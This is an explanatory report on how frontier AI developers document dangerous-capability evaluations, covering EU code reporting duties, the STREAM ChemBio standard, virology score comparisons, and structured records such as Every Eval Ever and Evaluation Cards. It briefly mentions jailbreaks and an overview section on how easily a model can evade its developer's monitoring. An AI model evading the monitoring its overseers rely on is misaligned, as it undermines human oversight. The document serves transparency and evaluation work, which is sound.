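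A company that tests for the four named risks in parallel, and allows 20 business days for each, needs about four weeks before it can finish its report. To address this burden, the drafters say the detail should be proportionate to the risk. Small and medium-sized companies can write shorter reports, related models can sometimes share one, and a company doesn't have to repeat information the AI Office already has. These concessions help small developers more than the largest ones, which is reasonable because the largest developers make most of the riskiest models and can afford the work.

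Confidentiality is a harder problem, since a Model Report may describe security weaknesses, unreleased methods and development plans. The AI Office has the same duty of confidentiality as for the Form. The code also allows for plans to change, so a company shouldn't be bound by its six-month forecast. The German submission also objected that outside evaluators would get access "far beyond the still-evolving norms". The final text still requires adequate access, but evaluators must have security procedures and agree to protect commercial secrets. Keeping evaluators out would avoid some leaks, but would leave the AI Office relying on the developer's own tests.

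Anthropic signed the code but stressed the need for flexibility because AI changes quickly, and OpenAI wants the EU's rules to be "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based". Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. According to *AI Act*, a guide to the code by the law firm UGGC Avocats, the Commission said that companies outside the code would face stricter controls.

Flexibility also makes the wording vague. The chapter repeatedly requires signatories to take "appropriate" measures, which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Measures can qualify by following best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. But "best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as best. If the leading companies all tested for too little time, a regulator might struggle to show from this definition alone that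 one of them had fallen short. The reference to the state of the art helps, because the glossary defines it as going beyond best practice.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs defend their work, describing rounds of feedback, legal constraints and difficult trade-offs. The chapter also explains that its wording is open because AI develops quickly, and that signatories should therefore interpret the text by its purpose. This is a fair defence, since a code that named particular tests in 2025 would already need revising. But a company has to finish its report before anyone has settled what the wording requires, and two careful companies may interpret it differently.

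The European Commission has started to clarify some of the details. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1, even though that measure already lists conditions under which a company can presume it has complied. Commitment 7 has no such list, and a similar guide could explain how much detail Measure 7.2 requires in a "detailed justification".

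## How to report a test result so that it can be compared

The EU code requires developers to give the AI Office the tasks, scoring and elicitation behind their test results, but it doesn't list the details that belong under each. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) lists such details in 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports".

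The team of eight included Rishi Bommasani of the Transparency Index and people from METR, the policy research institute GovAI, and SecureBio, which writes biological tests for AI models. They took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They started with chemical and biological weapons because security researchers have studied that kind of misuse closely and developers seem to agree more on danger thresholds there than in most other areas.

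STREAM applies to benchmarks, here meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It doesn't apply in full to red-teaming, where experts try to make a model misbehave, or to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

### The six categories

The first category, threat relevance, has three criteria. The developer states which ability the test measures and which threat it bears on, including the type of attacker. It also explains whether a score could "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, gives the score ranges, and states whether it chose them before running the test. Finally, it prints a sample question and answer, with sensitive parts blacked out, and notes whether the question is typical.

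STREAM gives an example answer for every criterion, mostly about invented tests and companies. In the example for score ranges, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, because science undergraduates score 60% on the test. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has those skills, and the developer would test further. Readers need these ranges to interpret the score, because an easy test can help rule out dangerous skills but can't prove that a model has them.

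Test construction, grading and scoring is the largest category, with nine criteria. Three apply to every test: the number of questions, the answer format and scoring method, and who wrote and checked the answer key. The other six apply to tests that need a grader, three for human graders and three for AI graders. Answer format matters because a model can sometimes pick the right option from patterns in the choices. Graders matter because experts disagree, and because AI graders have favoured models from their own family. In one example of good reporting, three experts grade every response without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They differ on 23% of questions, discuss those, and leave out the 7% of responses they can't agree on.

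Under model elicitation, the developer names the exact model version, lists the active safeguards, and describes how it tried to draw out the model's full ability. At a minimum, that description covers prompts, tools, sampling (how many answers the model generated and how the developer chose among them) and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps). For full credit, the developer adds details such as example prompts and limits on time and tokens. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. On two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored better with its safeguards than without, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals can also damage a model's abilities.

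The criteria for reporting model performance are summary scores, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and results under other test conditions. The summary usually gives the average and the best score, since one dangerous answer may matter more than a harmless average. The sample answer on test conditions shows how much they can change a result. The same invented model scores 47.3% in the standard set-up, 52.6% with more scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has more time and tokens and the best of five answers is counted. If one company published the first figure and a competitor with an equally able model published the last, the competitor's model would look far more dangerous.

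The five baseline criteria give readers something to compare the score with. If the developer tested people, it reports their number, qualifications and scores, how it recruited them, and how much time, help and pay they received. Underpaid or rushed experts do badly, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. If the developer didn't test people, it explains why and offers another reference point, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying only on older models, because each new model can then seem only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

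The last five criteria cover how the developer interprets the results, and apply once to the whole set of tests. The developer states its conclusion about risk and how much each test contributed to it. It names the evidence that would have changed the conclusion, and states whether it registered this with anyone beforehand. It forecasts the model's performance over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. It also reports how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and describes any notable disagreements. In the example answer on disagreement, three of eight team members object to the risk rating, and the developer reports each objection, the 2–1 vote of an outside panel, and the compromise senior managers chose.

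### How a report earns its points

For each criterion, a developer earns half a point for reporting the required minimum, one point for also reporting a further set of details, and nothing for reporting less than the minimum. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or something similar, and the full point also requires the number of runs. A developer that reports only the number of runs therefore gets no points for uncertainty.

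A model card has to include the information needed to interpret a test result, even if another document already reports it. For example, if a benchmark's original paper reports how human experts scored, the developer still has to repeat those figures in the card. This is more work for the developer, but readers don't have to search several papers to interpret one number.

McCaslin and colleagues think a report that misses full marks on any applicable criterion doesn't contain enough information for independent scrutiny. They kept the half points to recognise companies that make a partial effort in good faith.

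The team replaced vague questions with specific ones to discourage superficial answers. A developer can answer "how was the test developed?" with a sentence about rigorous methods, but needs facts to answer a question about the question-writers' experience in the field. After five people tried a draft on two real model reports, the team clarified the wording that had caused trouble.

STREAM grades only how a test is reported. A developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and earn every point, although an expert could tell from the description that the test was poor. A high STREAM score therefore doesn't mean that a model is safe.

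### Three reports from spring 2025

Three members of the team then used the standard to grade OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The companies had published these reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose them partly for their detail, since some other companies had published no report on their main model or had written too little about these tests to grade.

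Two analysts graded most tests independently, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then discussed every grade, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each report met at least partly. The first two rows show the variation within one report, and the last two show Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's best results on any test.

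| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions about laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A virology test; a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge | 5 of 19 on each | 26% |

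Together, the companies' reports met more of the study's criteria than any one report did. Of the 23 criteria in the study's summary, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Each company could therefore improve a lot by copying what its competitors did. For example, all three reports included a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result but left out the human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no intervals.

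No report met the other seven criteria. The most notable were printing an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what results would have changed the conclusion. Worries about security or about models training on leaked questions may explain the missing examples, and commercial secrecy may explain some of the gaps on elicitation. Neither fully explains the third gap. OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" for its tests, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but readers couldn't tell how many thresholds a model had to cross, or in what combination, before the company raised its risk rating.

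The lack of a sample question mattered most for Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. Readers couldn't look the questions up, so they couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan several steps ahead. One redacted example would have shown them which, while keeping the other 32 questions private.

Reed and colleagues also showed how human scores change the meaning of a chart. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see steady progress but little else. Adding experts' scores showed that the model was ahead of them on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had to pick every correct answer while the model had to pick only one, a difference disclosed beneath the study's chart. This probably exaggerates the model's lead on that test, and it breaks the measurement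 condition for comparability.

The study is small, and all three graders had helped to write the standard. They concluded that applying it "unavoidably required some subjective judgement", even though McCaslin and colleagues had tried to minimise it. Their totals are a reasonable guide to which subjects companies neglected in spring 2025, but a difference of one or two criteria between companies means little.

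### One virology test, two answer formats

The virology test also shows how a difference in answer format alone can mislead readers who compare scores over time. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test gives models a problem in a laboratory procedure and a list of possible answers. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 used a version with one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later published its recommended format, which requires the model to select every correct answer and gives no credit for a partly correct list. SecureBio's own results in that format showed a clear gap between the two models.

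By September 2026 OpenAI had switched to the harder format. OpenAI reports in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 55.78%.

| Model | Who ran the test | Answer format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | One correct answer | 59% |
| o3 | OpenAI | One correct answer | 59% |
| o1 | SecureBio | Every correct answer | 35% |
| o3 | SecureBio | Every correct answer | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Every correct answer | 55.78% |

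In the same format, Astra's virology score is almost 12 points higher than o3's. A reader who took o3's score from one OpenAI card and Astra's from another would instead conclude that OpenAI's scores had fallen slightly in seventeen months. The same-format comparison is still imperfect, because SecureBio ran one test and OpenAI the other, and they may have given the models different amounts of help.

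OpenAI stated the format in both cards. In the o3 card, it didn't explain how its choice of format affected the scores, but in the Astra card it explained that it had followed SecureBio's preferred settings. The change matches the advice of Reed and colleagues, but SecureBio had published its own recommendation, so STREAM may not have been the reason.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

The September 2026 cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both meet the most basic requirement under results interpretation because each company states a conclusion about risk. The conclusions are similar. OpenAI treats Astra as High for biological and chemical risk, which means it could give a novice meaningful help with a known severe threat. It does not treat Astra as Critical, the level for a model that could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. Anthropic likewise placed Opus 5.5 between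 its thresholds for known and new weapons.

A reader can see how much evidence supports such a conclusion by checking Astra's biological tests against STREAM. OpenAI uses four tests for the High threshold. The table applies eight criteria to the written descriptions of three of them: the virology test, the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, and a test of tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down).

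| Criterion | Virology | ProtocolQA | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 322 | 108 | 60 |
| Answer format | Every true statement out of four to ten | Short written answer | One of four choices |
| Who wrote the questions | PhD-level virologists, including PhD candidates, with peer review | FutureHouse, a research organisation; OpenAI then adapted them | OpenAI with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific |
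| Example question | None | None | None |
| Effect of refusals | 55.78%, or 63.11% adjusted | 41.36%, or 45.37% adjusted | 63.33%, or 90.00% adjusted |
| Human experts | 36 virologists, average 22.1% | 19 scientists with PhDs and over a year of laboratory work | Number not given |
| Experts' time and resources | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Elicitation methods | General statement only | General statement only | General statement only |

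OpenAI does well on the first two criteria. It also explains that it made ProtocolQA open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic, the kind of explanation that was missing for o3's virology score. However, it doesn't say in the ProtocolQA passage who or what graded the written answers, and STREAM has three criteria on that.

Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation in the 2025 reports, and OpenAI doesn't give one here either. It writes that it tried various methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the results are a lower bound on what the model can do. That warning is useful, but an outside tester couldn't repeat the work from this description.

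OpenAI handles refusals much better. Astra refuses some questions because its training discourages it from giving certain biological advice, so a raw score can understate what it knows. OpenAI gives both the raw score and an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct. On the tacit knowledge test, the raw score counts 38 of 60 answers as correct, and the adjusted score adds 16 questions on which Astra refused or gave only a partial, safe answer. The raw score is below OpenAI's 80% threshold and the adjusted score is above it, so the verdict depends on the adjustment.

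Counting every refusal as correct is deliberately generous. Because OpenAI published both figures, a reader can also check a more moderate assumption, that Astra would have done as well on the other 16 questions as on the 44 it answered fully. It got 38 of those 44 right, so its overall score would have been about 86%, still above the threshold.

OpenAI publishes its thresholds for these tests and explains how it set them. For virology, the expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% as an estimate of the 80th percentile. Astra easily passed that threshold but missed the ProtocolQA threshold of 54%, which is also the experts' 80th percentile. OpenAI reports that Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests, and that two of those three tests may be too easy to be worth keeping.

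The written descriptions don't give margins of error for these scores. If the questions are a random sample of those a test could contain, the margin is roughly five points either way for virology, nine for ProtocolQA and twelve for tacit knowledge. The range around Astra's adjusted ProtocolQA score of 45.37% just reaches the 54% threshold. Astra probably fell short, but reporting the score to two decimal places makes the result look more certain than it is.

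OpenAI also says that further wet-lab uplift studies, in which volunteers do real laboratory work with and without the model, might lead it to reconsider the High rating. It doesn't say what result would be enough, but the reports of spring 2025 didn't name any evidence that could change their conclusions.

The virology score is the most promising one to compare with a Claude model. Anthropic included the Virology Capabilities Test in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, among its tests for help with known weapons. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) for its contribution to the test. Such corrections matter because readers need to know whose judgement the answer key reflects, which is why STREAM requires developers to identify who designed a test.

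The shared name meets only the first of the four conditions for comparability, that both documents report the item. To compare a Claude score with Astra's 55.78%, a reader would also need the same question set, the same rule that every correct answer must be selected, similar tools and limits, the exact model version, and the same treatment of refusals. OpenAI's two ways of counting refusals put Astra's scores more than seven points apart, so two equally able models could differ by that much because one company published the raw score and the other the adjusted one.

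Tests for the higher threshold overlap less. OpenAI lists a test of AAV capsid packaging, and so does Anthropic in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5. AAV is a largely harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy, and the model has to predict which altered versions of its outer shell will assemble properly. This is a sensible place to look for a common result, though the two companies could use different data or scoring.

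Anthropic's other tests for this threshold include designing RNA sequences, while OpenAI has replaced two of its three earlier tests with three new ones. MCNAIR, which reviewed the biological risk finding for Claude Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can help people with basic technical training obtain known weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. As a result, scores on the older, shared tests matter less to Anthropic's decision, and the two companies have the least in common on the tests that matter more.

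### Sensitive details, effort and age

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details, since a sample question might help an attacker and a list of successful jailbreaks certainly could. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out such details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. They also changed or dropped criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive.

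This protects the details, but readers have to trust the independent body, and they can't use what it saw to compare two models. The body's independence also needs checking. SecureBio, which assesses models for developers before release, follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and adds practices of its own. It has published its own reports, including one on GPT-5.5, so readers don't have to rely on a developer's summary of the findings. But SecureBio also wrote the virology test in OpenAI's card and helped to write STREAM. If it vouched for the way a company reported that test, it would be partly judging its own work, so a government institute might be a better choice.

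The second objection is the effort. Astra's card covers ten biological tests, including two that OpenAI is retiring. At roughly 15 criteria per test, plus the five on interpretation, a full report would need about 150 entries, written while the company is hurrying to release a model. Much of this is repetition, since a developer can describe the threats, the model versions and its standard elicitation methods once and refer back to them. McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many criteria well in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page template with sentences to complete. Most entries record choices the testers have already made. Human baselines and extra test conditions take the most work, but STREAM gives full credit to a developer that skips them and explains why, as long as it supplies another reference point in place of the human baseline.

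A checklist can also become outdated, but STREAM is less prone to this than a template with a field for each benchmark, because it names no tests. When OpenAI replaces a saturated benchmark, STREAM's questions about format, graders and baselines still apply to the new one. McCaslin and colleagues called the standard "version 1" because they expected to revise it, and it was still the latest version when Reed and colleagues did their grading in October 2025. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, the area in which Astra has its highest risk rating.

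Uplift studies would need more new criteria. Reed and colleagues did not grade these studies, although they are the evidence that OpenAI says might change Astra's rating. STREAM has only preliminary advice on them, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. One problem is that a volunteer might learn far more from a model over several months than in the few days before a release. Researchers also can't let volunteers make anything dangerous, so they use harmless substitutes that may be easier or harder to produce. Nor can they recruit real attackers, so they have to guess which volunteers resemble them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers report how they chose the task and whether they consulted experts, and suggest borrowing from clinical trial reporting rules such as CONSORT.

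## Machine-readable records of test results

A machine-readable record is a file in which every field has a fixed name and every entry a fixed format, so that software can find the same item in each file. Without such records, two developers could both follow STREAM fully and still publish results that software can't match, because one writes "GPT-4" and the other "gpt-4-0613". People can often guess that two such names belong together, but they can't do this by hand for thousands of results.

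Even databases built for comparison can list the same model or organisation under more than one name. Every Eval Ever, a public database of AI test results, launched in February 2026. The paper of the same name (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 25 models with the most test runs in the database. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" is seventh with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is eighth with 604. Their combined 1,214 runs would put the model second, just ahead of GPT-4. A list of organisations that supplied data also has separate rows for the "Allen Institute for AI" and "Ai2", which are the same institute. All these entries are complete, and a shared heading such as "Model name" wouldn't have prevented the split.

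Scores listed under the same test name can also be measured differently. Meta's LLaMA 65B has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the general knowledge test MMLU. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the programs that put a test's questions to a model and mark the answers. Two model cards could have listed these scores under "MMLU" without mentioning the harness.

### What a record contains

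Every Eval Ever stores each test run as a JSON file, a plain-text format that pairs field names with values. The table shows how the file's five parts would describe the virology score in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The entries are illustrative and don't come from OpenAI or the database.

| Part of the record | What it holds | Possible entry for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, and whether it comes from a document or a test run | OpenAI, first party, from a document |
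| Model | Developer, model name, and the service or software that ran the model | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
| Settings | Temperature (how random the answers are), maximum answer length and so on | Probably blank, because OpenAI describes its methods only in general terms |
| Results | The score, its scale, and whether higher or lower is better | 0.5578 on a scale from 0 to 1; a second entry of 0.6311 with refusals counted as correct |
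| Individual answers (optional) | Each question, answer and mark | Blank |

The entry for whether a higher or lower score is better matters because, as Batzner and colleagues point out, 0.31 is a good score on a test of toxic output and a poor one on a coding test. Astra's two virology scores would also need different metric names, or software would find two different results for one model on one test, with no explanation.

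Contributors can leave most fields blank, because few existing results come with full details and a stricter format would have excluded most of them. Converters automatically translate the output of three widely used testing frameworks. A program checks that each new record has the required fields and the right types of data, but it doesn't check whether the score is right. Nobody can overwrite an accepted record, so a contributor who finds an error has to file a correction, and both LLaMA scores stay in the database.

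Detailed records can stop people from comparing measures that share a name but are calculated differently. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. Some programs average the model's errors over tokens and others over words. Batzner and colleagues calculated it both ways for two small models on the same text. Llama-2-7B's perplexity was about half of OPT-6.7B's when averaged over tokens (5.47 versus 10.86), but only 28% lower when averaged over words (8.79 versus 12.29).

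The optional part on individual answers can explain why summary scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, on three models and compared each answer with the official records. They couldn't compare answers for one test because the order of the data had changed, so the two runs had used different examples. For another test, the official records held only empty answers from a model called Pythia, which therefore scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia gave answers but still scored badly.

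By May 2026 the database covered 2,273 benchmarks and 22,235 models from 31 reporting formats, though duplicate names mean the real number of models is probably lower. About 71% of the runs came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers often omit settings. Every result included a model name, but on average across the 31 formats, only 30% gave the number of samples behind the score and 23% gave the temperature.

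IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the database's summary results would cost up to $370,000, even without the most expensive kinds of tests. IBM's researchers helped lead the project, but the argument for reusing results applies to anyone who pays for tests, provided the records are detailed enough for a second user to trust.

### From a score to a path

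Every Eval Ever leaves users of its data to match names themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that does the matching and offers a summary view and a research view of each result. Both projects belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, and share several authors.

The website takes test results from Every Eval Ever, descriptions of benchmarks from Auto-BenchmarkCards, and details such as a model's size and release date from two public catalogues. Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to write a card from a benchmark's paper and data pages, then checks the facts in a second step.

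The software first breaks each record into single scores. For instance, one HELM record for GPT-4o holds five benchmark scores and their average. The software turns it into six rows and labels the average as a summary so that the average isn't mistaken for a sixth benchmark.

The software then looks up every model, benchmark and metric in a list of known names. If it finds no exact match, it tries again ignoring capitals and punctuation, and then strips a few known endings, such as those for compressed copies of a model. If a name still doesn't match, the software leaves it unchanged and flags it for a person to review. When it matches "GPT-4o 2024-11-20" to GPT-4o, it keeps the date in a separate field. A reader can therefore look up GPT-4o in general or one exact version, which is the fourth condition for comparability.

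The software matches the names of models much more accurately than those of tests. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of 200 names of each type and found that the software had correctly handled 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors were independent, a result with one randomly chosen name of each type would have all three right about 66% of the time. The software is probably more accurate for well-known names. An error can merge two different benchmarks and create a false disagreement, or split one benchmark in two and hide a real disagreement.

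Names can mislead language models too. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort the benchmarks into subjects by name alone, and it filed JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade other models' answers, under law. The researchers corrected that error and more than a dozen others.

After the matching, every score has a path with five levels. If a document gives GPT-5's score on MATH as 0.994, the path shows what that means:

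| Level | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Family | MATH | A group of related mathematics benchmarks |
| Composite | Artificial Analysis | A company's collection of tests, which includes this one |
| Benchmark | MATH-500 | The set of problems GPT-5 attempted |
| Split | advanced-math | The part of the benchmark the score covers |
| Metric | Accuracy | The scoring rule |

Not every benchmark belongs to a composite. Three organisations have reported GPT-5's score on MATH-500, with figures ranging from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). A reader can see from the path that all three scores belong to the same benchmark, and can look for another cause of the difference.

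However, the five levels describe only the test, not the model's settings. Reuel and colleagues give both 0.994 and 98.9% as Artificial Analysis results for GPT-5 on MATH-500. The two figures may cover different splits or different settings of GPT-5, and the reader would need the settings in the record to be sure.

### The four signals

Evaluation Cards attaches four signals to the results, which the team chose after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing practitioners:

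| Signal | What it tells the reader | Fields it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether somebody else has the basic settings to rerun the test | Temperature and maximum answer length; for AI agents, also the harness, the plan for the evaluation and its limits |
| Completeness | How much documentation a benchmark has | 28 fields, including its purpose, data, scoring and known limitations |
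| Provenance | Who reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries | The tester's relationship to the developer; risk labels from the benchmark's card |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model and path disagree | At least two scores, the scale, the settings and the testers |

A result needs only two settings filled in to pass the reproducibility check, though a tester would also need the prompts and perhaps the hardware to get the same score. The software measures completeness by giving each of the 28 fields a mark between 0 and 1 and taking the average. The comparability signal appears when two scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which for accuracy means five percentage points. The software checks for differences between set-ups and between testers.

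Reuel and colleagues award no grades or pass marks. A missing field shows up as missing, and the reader decides how much it matters.

### What the audit found

The team applied the signals to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results. The figures here follow the paper's body, which reports 12 interviews. The abstract gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews.

| Finding | Share | Counted over |
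|---|---|---|
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Median completeness | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks, 28 fields each |
| Only one party reported the result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Scores differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups with scores from several organisations |

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. On average, the records of the outsiders' results included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the records of the developers' results included none. This is good evidence that the settings are rarely recorded where software can use them, but weaker evidence that developers keep them secret. A developer may have printed the temperature in a PDF, and whoever copied the score into the database may have left it out.

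The median completeness score is three fields out of 28, largely because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which supplies much of the documentation. Among GPT-5's benchmarks, those with a card scored 93% and those without scored 11%. The maximum is about 93% because no benchmark has an entry for preregistration or maintenance status, two of the 28 fields. In practice, the score mostly reflects whether the database holds a card for a benchmark, and a well-documented benchmark without one would still get about 11%.

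The disagreement rate also depends on which results are counted. Of all the pairs that more than one party reported, 7.2% differed by more than the threshold. The 51.9% figure covers only the 181 groups in which the software could compare scores from several organisations, a small part of the database. Some of the disagreements may also be matching errors. In the paper's example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

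The audit also found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of agentic results but just 0.8% of safety results. The safety figure is surprisingly low, since frontier developers' system cards contain many safety tests that no outsider can run. Many of those results may be missing from the database.

### Testing the 5% threshold

A fixed threshold does not account for the size of a test. Suppose two organisations each test a model on 200 questions, and it gets 140 right (0.70) in one test and 152 right (0.76) in the other. The 0.06 gap exceeds the threshold, so Evaluation Cards would flag it.

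If each organisation drew its own 200 questions, the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of gap to expect from chance, is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 200) ≈ 0.044

The gap is therefore about 1.35 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a real difference between the tests. Evaluation Cards wouldn't flag scores of 0.70 and 0.74 on tests of 10,000 questions each, even though those scores would be more than six standard errors apart, a gap that chance almost never produces.

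The calculation changes if both organisations used the same 200 questions, as they usually do with a public benchmark. Suppose the model answered 16 questions correctly only in the second test and four only in the first. The scores are still 0.70 and 0.76, but the gap is now about 2.7 standard errors, because the results matched on the other 180 questions. A reader needs the individual answers to work this out, which is a good reason to include the optional part of an Every Eval Ever record.

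Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold ignores sampling variance, and they may later set a different one for each metric. A better rule would need the number of questions, which most records don't include. Until records include it, the flag is most useful as a reason to check the settings. It works poorly near the top of a scale, where scores of 0.95 and 0.99 count as agreement even though the error rate at 0.95 is five times as high.

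### Numbers for safety hazards

Records of test scores have no obvious place for weaknesses that users find after release. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025) propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, which lists a system's known hazards and fixes alongside its design, models and safeguards. Software would generate the card as a structured file for each new version of the system.

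Each hazard gets an identifier such as ASH-2025-0023, made up of the abbreviation for AI Safety Hazard, the year and a running number. The idea comes from CVE numbers, which the software industry uses so that everyone refers to the same security flaw in the same way.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate the card with an invented health chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company assigns the problem the number ASH-2025-0142, makes a safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and changes the chatbot's standing instructions. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card with the hazard number, the date and the parts of the system that changed. A customer's software could read the new card and, for example, block any system with a hazard that has no recorded fix.

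Such a history would also help with frontier models. A customer who had copied Astra's original HealthBench scores would have had to notice OpenAI's correction themselves. With a structured list of changes, their software could have found it.

The numbering is the weak point because no central body issues hazard numbers. Each company would assign its own, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit is "not an ideal solution". Two companies could give the same jailbreak different numbers or disagree about what counts as a new hazard. In the chatbot example, the safety team recognises the celebrity trick as a variant of a known hazard but gives it a new number, while another team might have added it to the old entry. Until one body settles such questions, customers can use the numbers to follow one company's fixes but not to compare how many hazards different companies have.

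A public list of hazards could also help attackers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose publishing a general description of each hazard and sharing the exact prompts and filter settings only with trusted recipients.

### Whether frontier developers use these formats

In September 2025 Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote that most cards were PDFs and web pages and that very few had a structure that software could read. The list of data suppliers in Every Eval Ever is newer but only indirect evidence. It includes Google DeepMind, with 108 runs (about 0.05% of the total), but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

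Volunteers can convert results from any public page, so the 108 runs don't prove that Google DeepMind publishes its model cards in this format. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish structured records elsewhere, so their absence doesn't prove that they publish none. Their models are in the database, and GPT-4o has more runs than any other model, but other organisations supplied the results.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how a developer or outside tester can send a record to Hugging Face's Community Evals, so that the score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record. This method suits downloadable models on Hugging Face better than closed ones such as Astra, which generally have no page there.

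A developer that already runs its tests in Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, would have little technical work to do, because Every Eval Ever has a converter for Inspect files. The converter would also copy the temperature, the limits and, where the files include them, the individual answers, so the developer would have to decide which of those it was willing to publish.

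## Layers for different readers: summary, full report and restricted information

Software can use every field of a detailed record, but most people want only a few of them, and some fields are too sensitive to publish. Developers and researchers deal with this by splitting documentation into layers, in three ways:

- Layering by length puts a summary in front of a full text, for readers with different amounts of time.
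- Layering by reader presents the same evidence in plain language to some people and in technical detail to others.
- Layering by access gives some information to everyone and more to those with a right to it, such as downstream providers and regulators.

One document can combine them. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, for instance, shortens the company's system cards and also explains their technical terms.

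### The developers' own summaries

OpenAI published a separate safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model and reprinted the overview as the first section of the system card. The overview has seven numbered points in roughly 800 words, about 2% of the card's length. They cover cyberattacks, jailbreaks, alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), how OpenAI monitors the model, how easily the model can evade that monitoring, its conduct in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk conversations.

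Anthropic summarizes Claude Opus 5.5 at several lengths. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), has a short paragraph on safety near the top. The Transparency Hub has a longer account in plain language, and the system card opens with an executive summary arranged by type of test.

Google's model card is itself the short layer, and Google DeepMind has one for Gemini 4 Argon.

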